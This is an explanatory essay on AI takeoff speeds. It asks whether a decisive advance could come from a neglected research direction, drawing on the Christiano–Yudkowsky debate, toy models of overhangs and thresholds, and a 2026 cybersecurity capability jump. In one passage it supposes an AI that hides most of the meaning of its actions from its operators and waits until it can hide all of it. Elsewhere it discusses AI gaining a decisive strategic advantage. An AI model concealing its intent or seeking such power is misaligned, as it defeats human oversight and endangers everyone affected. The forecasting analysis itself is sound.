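# Could a decisive AI advance come from a direction the competitive industry underfunds?

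## What the question asks

Many people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to improve without sudden jumps, because well-funded firms compete to take every profitable step as soon as it becomes possible. Others expect the most important advance to come suddenly, from a line of research those firms have mostly ignored. Both views can be right if competition smooths progress only in the directions where firms compete. It then matters a great deal how much of AI research lies outside those directions.

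The answer affects how people should prepare, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If progress is gradual, governments and researchers can see the transformation under way and test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. If the advance is sudden, most people will still think transformative AI is decades away shortly before it arrives. Safety measures then have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever has the first such system controls what happens next.

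### How labs build leading models in 2026

The leading AI models are large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

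*MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) gives figures for one such model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, then put it through an intermediate stage of training rich in records of AI agents at work. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model tried 1,568 tasks 16 times each, which came to about 25,000 attempts and roughly three billion tokens. Software compared the attempts at each task to decide which to reinforce. The reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 58.4 to 72.6, with the score rising steadily as spending increased. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives far less detail but also describes pretraining on web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by further training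 to shape the model's behaviour.

A research direction is a line of work defined by its method, such as scaling language models or copying the brain's learning algorithm. A paradigm is a direction broad enough to have its own basic learning method, so progress in one paradigm need not carry over to another. The current recipe counts as one paradigm, since each addition to it kept what was already there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces the recipe from the Transformer, a network design from 2017, through the discovery that larger models trained on more data reliably improve, to OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1, which showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason in steps. Xiaomi's model still has a standard Transformer at its core.

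In these models, reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, though one could argue that it is a second learning method and deserves its own name. Xiaomi's software discards any task on which all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, because such a task provides no training signal. Pretraining therefore has to produce a network that already succeeds some of the time.

The boundary between one AI paradigm and the next is partly a matter of taste. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) pictured AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asked how far back language models and some future system would share a common ancestor. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's approach would branch off after deep learning (the training of many-layered networks, which took its modern form around 2010) but before language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine insights from deep learning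 with something else. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on making brain-like AI safe, wants a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. He points out that even two kinds of network trained on the same text, the Transformer and the older LSTM, improve at different rates with more computing power. A wholly different algorithm would have its own curve, which would be hard to predict from the trends of today's models.

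### Fast progress and sudden progress

Progress is smooth if it follows its previous trend, however fast that trend is. A discontinuity, or jump, is progress far above the trend, and its size is how many years early it comes.

Suppose, in an example adapted from Alexander, that an AI's ability starts at 0.1 points and triples every year. The middle column below shows this progress, which is very fast and perfectly smooth. In the right-hand column, somebody finds a new approach in year 5 that raises the AI's ability to the level otherwise due in year 7, and the tripling then resumes.

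| Year | Smooth tripling | Tripling with a two-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 218.7 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 656.1 |
| 7 | 218.7 | 1,968.3 |

If 100 points is the level of a capable human, the smooth path crosses it during year 7, and that year's progress will seem sudden to most people. In Alexander's account, an early tripling leads to a paper in a third-tier journal and a later one transforms society, though the rate never changed. Conversely, a gain much smaller than a tripling can be a jump ahead of the trend. If a technology normally improves by 5 percent a year and then gains 71 percent in one year, it has made eleven years of progress in one, a jump of ten years.

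*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a fast rise in scores on a coding benchmark, from 49 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 97 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The rise came through a series of models over those 21 months rather than in a single leap, though a test that stops at 100 percent is poorly suited to detecting a jump near its top. Forecasts can also show fast progress without a leap. In Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, about three years separate systems that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, from systems that can do all of them, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year. Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared this to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

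Evidence that AI is moving very fast does not show whether a jump is coming. The answer also depends on the measure, since a technology can jump on one and stay on trend on another.

### Four kinds of neglect

A research direction is underfunded when it receives less money, computing power and talent than its expected value to society justifies. A small budget does not prove this, because an approach with almost no chance of working deserves almost no funding. The term covers four situations, and the industry would have much more warning of an advance in some than in others.

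In the extreme case the direction is unpursued, meaning that almost nobody works on it at a meaningful scale. Byrnes gives two examples from outside AI: wheels on suitcases, and the "torpedo bat" of 2025, a baseball bat with its thickest part moved to where the batter tends to hit the ball. Both could have been invented many years earlier. Such an advance surprises even specialists. It is also nearly impossible to identify beforehand, because somebody is usually already working on any direction a forecaster can name.

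More commonly, a few academics pursue the idea with little money. Byrnes thinks the path to human-level AI runs through such people, who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code openly. The industry could read all of it and still be surprised, because a toy result seldom shows whether a method will work at full size. The amount of warning depends on how much it costs to test the method at that size. If the test needs a data centre, the academics must first look for funding, which alerts others. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. If so, the first impressive result could come with very little warning.

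Neolabs are research-led AI startups, mostly founded since 2024, that raise large sums to pursue a particular approach before they have a product. Rivals know that such a company exists and roughly what it is trying, but its results are private, so they could misjudge how well the work is going. The timing and size of a success might surprise them, but the direction would not. They can also hedge by hiring people who know the method.

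Finally, a frontier lab may keep the approach alive at small scale. Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alexander expects that if language models stopped improving with scale, these labs would turn to new-paradigm proposals they "already have lying around" and try them one after another. This is a guess, and he lists no examples. If he is right, a success would surprise customers and rival labs, but it would be a poor example of the industry missing something, because a leading competitor already had the idea.

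An advance would therefore surprise the whole industry if it came from a direction nobody was pursuing, and probably if it came from an academic one. Success at a startup or inside a frontier lab would mostly surprise that company's rivals. But a frontier lab may be the most dangerous of the four sources in terms of the size of the jump, because of what forecasters call an overhang, meaning unused resources that a developer can apply at once when a new approach starts to work. Alexander notes that five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, mostly spent on scaling up. The chips now exist, so a lab willing to use them for a new method could skip much of that wait, whereas an academic with the same method would have to ask for them.

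### Better methods, jumps and decisive advances

Even a brilliant idea from a neglected corner might change little. Three outcomes need separating, because people often argue for one and conclude another.

A better method does something more effectively or with fewer resources than the method it replaces. Most better methods contribute to the existing trend without visibly changing it. Xiaomi pretrained its model with AdamW, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes). In early experiments, AdamW became less efficient as the batches for reinforcement learning got larger, so the team switched partway through training to a variant of Muon, an optimizer that adjusts whole tables of parameters together, while AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. *MiMo-V2.6* records no disruption from the change, and benchmark scores rose step by step in the next stage. Muon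 was a real improvement, but it was one of many contributions to an ordinary rise in performance.

A jump in capability breaks the trend on some measure. The usual example in AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Alexander accepts that it was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. It gave DeepMind prestige and a research result but no leverage over its competitors, because skill at Go was not valuable enough to shift power and DeepMind's lead did not extend to abilities that were.

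A decisive advance gives its owner a lead large and lasting enough to change who holds power or who dominates the industry. Writers on AI risk often use a narrower definition. Byrnes reserves "decisive strategic advantage" for an AI that could crush or co-opt all its competitors. Under either definition the lead has to last, and leads within the present paradigm have been short. In July 2026 alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all released flagship models, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* rates Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose parameters anyone can download, as competitive with the best closed systems. A jump that rivals can copy within a few months may make its inventor rich but leave the industry's ranking roughly unchanged.

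A decisive advance does not require a jump, either. Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered it less likely. For example, if ability triples every year, a developer six months ahead has a system about 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If growth gradually speeds up until ability triples every month, the same lead makes its system 729 times as capable. The gap may then be too wide to close, even though progress never jumped. This example makes the strong assumption that the leader can stay six months ahead while everyone else tries to buy, copy or steal the method.

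### The dispute since 2008

The argument is older than language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated it on a blog. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a leap to superintelligence taking between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano defended the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), arguing that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a thing first. He counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2021 without agreeing, although Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

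By then both sides had begun to argue about systems like GPT-3, and as language models improved, the gradual view became the usual one. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. His own case for a sudden advance rests on a different paradigm, one that could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years. Alexander replied in May 2026 that a new paradigm would most likely start wherever language models stopped and progress at the same rate. Byrnes and Alexander can agree that language models might stall and still disagree about how fast the next paradigm will advance.

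## The argument that competition makes progress smooth

The case for expecting gradual progress does not depend on language models or on any other particular method. It comes from *Takeoff speeds*, where Christiano argued roughly as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version.
2. Many people are trying to build it.
3. The worse version is nearly as valuable.
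4. So someone builds the worse version first, and the world feels most of the effects before the full version exists.

The worse version had a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to today's systems, so repeating the argument gives a smooth path. Competition matters because a single developer might skip the intermediate versions out of ambition or oversight. If dozens of developers are looking for something to sell, at least one will probably stop to sell each intermediate version.

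Christiano thought that an AI system slightly short of superintelligence would bring almost as much growth and military power as a superintelligence would. Whoever then built a superintelligence would face strong rivals in a world that AI had already changed.

The support for this argument is mostly historical. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post from the same year, Christiano thought it had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The argument also covers only the period before AI meets the conditions for explosive growth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that someone can accept it and still expect explosive growth after that.

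Christiano also made the argument in terms of money. If a developer can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and make enormous profits for those six months.

Suppose, for example, that X is $10 billion. Six months earlier, somebody could have spent $5 billion on a weaker system and recovered the money if it earned $5 billion before a better one replaced it. By the same reasoning, somebody should have spent $2.5 billion on a still weaker system six months before that. Spending climbs from $1.25 billion to $10 billion in eighteen months, with products on sale at every stage. That is very fast, but rivals and governments would see it happening. A developer could surprise them only by spending $10 billion on something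 that nobody had thought worth $5 billion.

### Precursors that achieve little

In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage and then argued about it with Christiano in a text chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records both.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted that a worse version comes first, but thought this often did not matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not just slower aeroplanes. Christiano's premise holds whether the worse version comes an hour or five years earlier, but only the longer interval gives anyone time to earn money from the worse version or prepare for the better one.

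Yudkowsky objected most to the idea that the worse, earlier version of a technology is nearly as valuable. A precursor might have 19 of the 20 critical ideas, or 95 percent of the technology, but less than 10 percent of the impact. Chimpanzees, by his estimate, have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. No cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. No earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas reached a tenth of Amazon's market value.

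Bitcoin and Amazon are weaker examples than they look. Buyers and sellers gather where others already are, so a slightly better product can take nearly the whole market, and its share overstates how much better it is. Both are also famous because they succeeded, and Christiano said he would not be surprised by a tenfold return on research spending in a case picked because it worked. A commenter in a later online discussion proposed a fairer test: average the returns on all startups, including the failures. An average return of 100 percent, when the rest of the economy earns 5, would refute the gradual view, while 10 percent would look like an ordinary reward for risk.

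Still, if AI markets work like this, a small technical lead could be enough to dominate the industry.

Informal evidence from the history of technology also counts against the idea that worse versions are nearly as good. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, noticed, without testing this rigorously, that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and that improvement is very quick afterwards. Christiano can accept this pattern, however, because in his account the useless first version provides the warning. He cares whether developers build that version before or after the point where it would be "a really really big deal", and he thinks they usually build it somewhat before.

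Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about Codex, the code-writing model OpenAI released in 2021. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still useless and expected a long series of bad coding assistants, each slightly better than the last. Coding models did go on to improve through many releases, as Christiano expected.

Chimpanzees and humans are a harder case for Christiano, because the example is about intelligence itself. Natural selection added relatively few genes to an ape that was good at ape tasks, and the resulting species could eventually build spaceships. Yudkowsky concluded that for some mind designs, a small addition produces a large gain in general ability. Christiano replied that evolution did not optimise chimpanzees for usefulness, and that traits often change abruptly when they are not being optimised. He argued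 that AI developers would optimise for usefulness all along, so their chimpanzee-level system would look nothing like a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thought this reply explained why the jump might not happen again but gave no positive reason to expect smooth progress.

### Thresholds

Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky answered that in a feedback loop, the difference between mediocre and great can be tiny. His example was an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons.

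The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose a steady source adds one neutron per generation. The pile then contains the newest neutron, k descendants of the previous one, k² descendants of the one before that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

settles at 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.9 the pile amplifies the source 10 times, with 0.99 it does so 100 times, and with 0.999 it does so 1,000 times. With k = 1.001 each term is larger than the last, so the total grows until something stops it.

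| Generations elapsed | Neutrons when k = 0.999 | Neutrons when k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 22 million |

For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. A system with k just below 1 would get a limited boost from working on itself, while one with k just above 1 would keep improving, even though their designs might be almost identical.

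The table also shows that crossing the threshold does not produce an immediate leap, because the two piles are still hard to tell apart after 100 generations. Neutron generations last a fraction of a second, so 10,000 of them pass quickly, but if each round of AI improvement took six months, 10,000 rounds would take 5,000 years. A sudden takeoff therefore needs either very short rounds or a k well above 1, and the analogy alone gives no reason to expect either.

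Christiano argued instead that AI would be joining a research effort that already worked. In his terms, total progress is x + y, where x comes from humans and y comes from AI and grows faster. When y catches up with x, the total starts to rise more steeply but does not jump. He imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then perhaps doubling its speed again six months later and again three months after that. In his view, if some system could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, another system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have become overwhelming first.

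Yudkowsky did not think anyone could measure AI progress well enough for "as fast as the humans" to mean anything. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. His complaint about measurement is fair, but it does not show that the two contributions do not add together.

Christiano himself raised the more damaging point. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. His argument for smooth progress holds only if people use mediocre systems. Something similar could happen with a neglected method. Researchers would have no reason to use it while it was worse than language models, and it might improve beyond mediocrity without anyone outside a small group noticing.

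Christiano also thought that if such thresholds were common, AI products should sometimes go from no value to enormous value, and he pressed Yudkowsky to bet on something that would show this. They found one clear disagreement, over whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance. Christiano first gave it 4 percent, then 8. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence from a single event. It is also poor evidence for a breakthrough from a neglected direction, since both systems were language models, the best-funded approach.

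### Whether the weaker system would pay for itself

The financing argument fails if nobody can make money from the cheaper system in the six months available. Yudkowsky thought regulation would often prevent this. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years. He said a company with world-ending AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He thought the modern economy rejects small improvements and rewards only those large enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin was.

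In reply, Christiano listed things AI could help produce, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and the contents of data centres. Some governments might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that all would.

Yudkowsky's argument from regulation is the weakest part of his case in the businesses where AI firms now compete hardest. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated product such as Codex. A developer needs even less permission to use a model in its own research. But a weaker system can also go unused because its owner prefers to wait. Yudkowsky imagined developers keeping quiet about an AI that is impressive enough to attract unwelcome attention but not yet good enough for their purposes. He also imagined an AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators,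 and so would have good reason to do nothing until it could hide all of it. In both cases, outsiders would see a jump even though a precursor existed and the technology had advanced smoothly.

### Which field has to be crowded

Even if the weaker version would be valuable and easy to sell, somebody still has to be trying to build it. Yudkowsky thought that a trillion dollars could go into AI research while the decisive system was "a weird prototype off to one side". The Wright brothers' spending was tiny compared with total spending on vehicles, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other medium-sized team with access to a large company's specialised chips was building a system just like it.

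Christiano agreed that large gains are easier where people have spent little. He explained AlphaGo as the result of a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard, but thought the jump was still equal to only a few years of progress. But he expected that by the time AI could transform the world, trillions of dollars would be invested in it and the main limit would be a shortage of skilled people. This answers the worry that AI as a whole might be too small a field, but not Yudkowsky's worry that the money might go to the wrong part of it.

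In the later online discussion, a commenter turned this into a more general objection. If progress is smooth in crowded fields and jumpy in uncrowded ones, the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Suppose a small group builds transformative AI using some new method, Technology X. A defender of the gradual view could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so the theory still held. But the theory can't be used to predict a jump if its defenders can choose the boundary afterwards.

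Christiano replied by defining a field by its goal instead of its method. He argued that many people will pursue an obviously valuable goal in many different ways, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress towards such goals is gradual on most measures. He would therefore be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. For algorithms, he roughly guessed that big jumps account for about 10 percent of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale.

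This is a good answer to the charge that the theory cannot be proved wrong, because Technology X would now count against it. But it makes the theory a claim about frequency, and rare events can matter most. Another commenter pointed out that a few inventions account for most of the replacement of older technologies. An investor in horse-drawn transport in the late 1800s could have correctly said that most new technologies do not leap over the competition, but the car would still have ruined the investment.

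Christiano thought the car supported his argument, since there were many bad cars before there were good ones. In his view, a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, improves faster and eventually overtakes it. In a small field nobody pays attention until that happens, but in a large field people notice earlier, and the new technology receives a significant fraction of the old one's investment well before overtaking it. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

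To see how much warning this gives, suppose the old method scores 100 points and improves by 20 percent a year, while the new one scores 10 points and doubles every year.

| Year | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 144 | 40 |
| 4 | 207 | 160 |
| 5 | 249 | 320 |
| 7 | 358 | 1,280 |

The new method takes the lead about halfway through year 5. The best available score doesn't jump, because the two methods are equal when they cross, but it then doubles every year instead of growing by a fifth. Anyone tracking both methods could have predicted the crossing years in advance, though the best score alone would have looked normal until year 5. By year 7, a firm that had stayed with the old method would be behind by a factor of more than three. So Christiano can be right that there is no jump, and the owner of the new method can still win decisively if rivals were watching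 only the leading method.

Christiano acknowledged that technologies sometimes appear suddenly. He attributed this mainly to private projects that put in perhaps 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, and thought such surprises were quickly becoming rarer. The neolabs of 2026 don't fit that expectation well, since they can put in far more work than that before outsiders see a result.

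The first commenter also asked which crossing matters. A method can beat its rivals in the laboratory long before it becomes a commercial product, and an AI can be dangerous without being on sale. Money that follows a promising result may turn a small team into a large one, but it does not help anyone predict the method long in advance. Christiano himself thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, though unlikely within five.

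### What has to be true for competition to smooth progress

Yudkowsky thought that Christiano was assuming a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could find out but that few yet know. In such a world, powerful companies would know which path led to transformative AI and how profitable it was, and they would already be paying for every profitable step. Nobody could spend $1 billion on the right method before someone else had spent $100 million on it. Companies in that world would also have had vaccine factories ready when Covid-19 arrived. Yudkowsky allowed that AI might come to resemble chipmaking, where many firms add small improvements in a known direction, although even there the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had got ahead of its competitors.

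Christiano's argument requires only that well-funded rivals take up a new method before it becomes decisive, even if nobody knew at the start that it was the right path. Whether they do depends partly on timing. If rivals need one year to notice the method, hire people and train their own version, they have two years to spare when the method takes three years to go from its first promising result to overtaking everything else. But if the first developer already has enough chips to get there in six months, the rivals will be six months too late.

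The early results also have to look promising to a funder. A method that scores below language models on every benchmark is easy to dismiss, even if it is improving faster.

Byrnes suggests that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. A comment on his *Foom & Doom 1* applied Christiano's reasoning to the amount of computing power. The commenter expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. This is plausible if early versions of an algorithm are wasteful and developers make it efficient later. But it also requires a wealthy backer, because someone with a big cluster must already be running the algorithm, and perhaps nobody is if the direction is neglected.

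The argument also requires spending to rise gradually. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the industry went from a historical total of $100 billion in research spending to spending $1 trillion in a single year, because firms would not have had time to try the cheaper steps in between. The argument further requires that firms are trying to improve the ability that turns out to matter. Christiano's answer about chimpanzees depends on this, since he expects smooth progress in what developers are optimising and accepts that almost anything else can change abruptly.

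## Whether smoothing reaches what firms do not aim at

Christiano expected smooth progress only on measures that firms deliberately try to improve because buyers or investors reward improvement. He conceded that a technology's other features "change rapidly all the time", in a passage he and Yudkowsky later argued about.

Effort uses up easy gains. Suppose engineers know ten tricks, each of which would improve some property of a product by 20 percent. If customers pay for that property, firms adopt each trick soon after somebody discovers it, and the property improves in ten small steps. If nobody pays for it, the tricks sit unused, and the first firm that cares about the property can adopt all ten in one release, making it about 6.2 times better (1.2¹⁰).

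Yudkowsky raised the case of an AI system that doesn't work until somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network in a steady range. Christiano thought this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the best system in the field, because the leading projects had already made the easy gains.

A property that firms ignore can also improve sharply as a side effect of other work, even if no one starts aiming at it. Carmakers adopted electric motors mainly to cut emissions, and this also made their cars much quieter at low speed.

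### What evolution was aiming at

Christiano's answer about chimpanzees, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, relies on this point. A chimpanzee's life has little to do with designing tools, doing science or passing on culture, so natural selection left simple improvements in those abilities unused. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain almost nothing from teaching the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. Once such an ability improves fitness, selection can begin to favour it very quickly. Christiano granted that something similar often happens within a single AI training run, though not across AI research as a whole.

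Yudkowsky thought the important part of human evolution, general intelligence, was a side effect of selection only for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people. Both explanations could be true, since selection may have begun to favor culture late and then produced much more than it was selecting for. But Christiano's explanation implies only that AI development would avoid the late start. A lab that trains its models on programming and office work could still end up with models that have abilities it did not train for.

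The nature of culture may also partly explain the jump. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt, on average. At 95 percent, it comes on the twentieth. A small improvement in memory or attention would double how long a skill survives, with no change in what selection favoured. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this arithmetic, from experiments by Lewis and Laland, to suggest that culture becomes useful abruptly as other abilities improve.

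It gives about even odds that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Both figures are rough guesses, but there is a good argument for the second being low. Researchers can miss a simple idea because nobody thinks of it or because the academic mainstream dismisses it. Probably nobody would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture before seeing a species that had it.

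### An ignored measure and an ignored method

On Christiano's account, evolution did not select for culture. A researcher who misses a simple idea is in a different position, because the researcher is trying to build a more capable AI and overlooks a way to do it.

An industry can ignore a measure or a method, and people often treat these as the same kind of neglect. It ignores a measure when nobody pays for the property being measured, as with quietness when carmakers cared only about emissions. It ignores a method when everybody wants the property but nobody tries a particular way of getting it. If an unfashionable learning algorithm turned out to be the best way to automate office work, it would be an ignored method, because firms already spend enormous sums on automating office work by other means.

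Christiano's concession covers measures that firms ignore, not methods they ignore, because he defined a crowded field by its goal. There is also a good reason to expect smaller jumps from an ignored method. The first serious attempt to improve a measure nobody has worked on can raise it enormously, because it may start very low. But when firms ignore only one method of improving a measure, their well-funded work on another has already raised the best available level, and users see no change until the ignored method beats it.

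Christiano also doubted that a method could be good for general problem-solving but useless for everything people were already doing with machine learning. "It's all the same stuff", he wrote. His view is plausible for a new training trick, which any lab can add to its language models, but less convincing for a separate paradigm, which might be useless for every commercial task until it was quite advanced.

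### Two routes to the same goal

A small model shows when an ignored method produces a jump. All its numbers are invented. Users care about one score and always choose the better of two methods:

performance = the larger of A and B

Route A gets nearly all the money. Its score starts at 16 and doubles every year. Route B gets very little. Its score starts at 1 but quadruples every year, because its easy gains have not been made yet. The last three columns give the best available score under different assumptions about B.

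| Year | Route A | Route B | B works at every stage | B works only from year 6 | A's chips move to B in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 128 | 128 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 262,144 |

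If B works at every stage, the two routes meet in year 4, and the best score rises faster from then on but doesn't jump. It is one year ahead of the old trend in year 5 and two years ahead in year 6. Someone who checked only in years 4 and 6 would see a sixteenfold rise where the trend predicted a fourfold one, and could easily call it a jump.

Now suppose B has a threshold, so that it does nothing useful until its last component works in year 6. The best score then jumps overnight from just under 1,024 to about 4,096, which route A would not have reached for another two years. If the last component had worked in year 3, nobody would have noticed, because B would have scored 64 against A's 128. So a threshold causes a jump only if B's other components have already improved enough for B to beat A once the last one works. Somebody must also have worked on B for six years without a useful result,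 which few firms would pay for.

The largest jump comes from an overhang. Suppose A's developers have 1,000 times as many chips as B's, and every tenfold increase in chips multiplies B's score by four. If one of them moves its chips to B in year 2, B's score rises by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, from 16 to 1,024. Route A scores 64 that year and would take four more years to reach 1,024. The jump takes about as long as one large training run.

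The lab that does this can avoid being surprised by trying smaller sizes first, as a careful lab probably would. With ten times its usual chips, B would have scored 64 and matched A, and with a hundred times it would have scored 256. But rivals would not see these intermediate results unless the lab published them or sold the weaker systems. Christiano bet that people would adopt a new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one, which would keep any leap small.

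The result depends heavily on how well B uses extra chips. If each tenfold increase multiplied its score by 1.5 instead of 4, moving all the chips would raise B to only 54, still below A.

In the terms of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, this depends on whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a lab can buy more chips instead of finding a good idea, so steady growth in computing power smooths over the irregular arrival of ideas. If they are complements, the same idea is worth more when more chips are available. In the model, a hundredfold gap in chips produces a two-year jump, and a thousandfold gap produces a four-year jump. A long boom in route A would therefore make a late discovery of route B more disruptive. The essay's tentative guess is that ideas and computing power were substitutes when AI programs relied heavily on knowledge of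 each task, and have become more complementary as researchers have come to prefer general methods that improve with computing power.

An overhang can also consist of trained models. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that R1 had probably been very cheap to produce because DeepSeek already had a strong pretrained model (quoted in BGR). He thought several companies could make good reasoning models for the same reason, though only until they had all spent much more on the new stage of training. If many firms hold the unused resource, they can all advance quickly without any of them necessarily gaining much of a lead.

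### A skill that Anthropic did not train for

The best-documented recent jump on a measure that a lab says it was not targeting is in computer security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to selected partners because it was so good at writing exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw in a program, for example to take control of the machine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

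Only Anthropic knows exactly what went into the training, and programming is closely related to writing exploits. Although this skill was untrained, Anthropic had been tracking its models' security skills on benchmarks.

The gains depend heavily on the measure. The last three rows below come from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Comparison | Mythos Preview |
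|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts (Claude Opus 4.6) | 181 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 (every other model on the standard set-up) | 21 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 157 |
| Simulated theft from 12 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) | $20 million (next-best model tested) | $35 million |

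The Firefox result is a little less dramatic than it looks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test of 250 attempts, which would make the success rate about 72 percent. But the test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success used the same two flaws. The model still beat the earlier models when the testers removed those flaws.

The theft figures look much more ordinary. Cheng and colleagues found that the amount Claude models could steal had been doubling every 1.1 months, and every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. At the faster rate, a 75 percent lead equals just over two weeks of progress. But Mythos Preview succeeded against all 12 contracts, so the test had little room left to record a jump.

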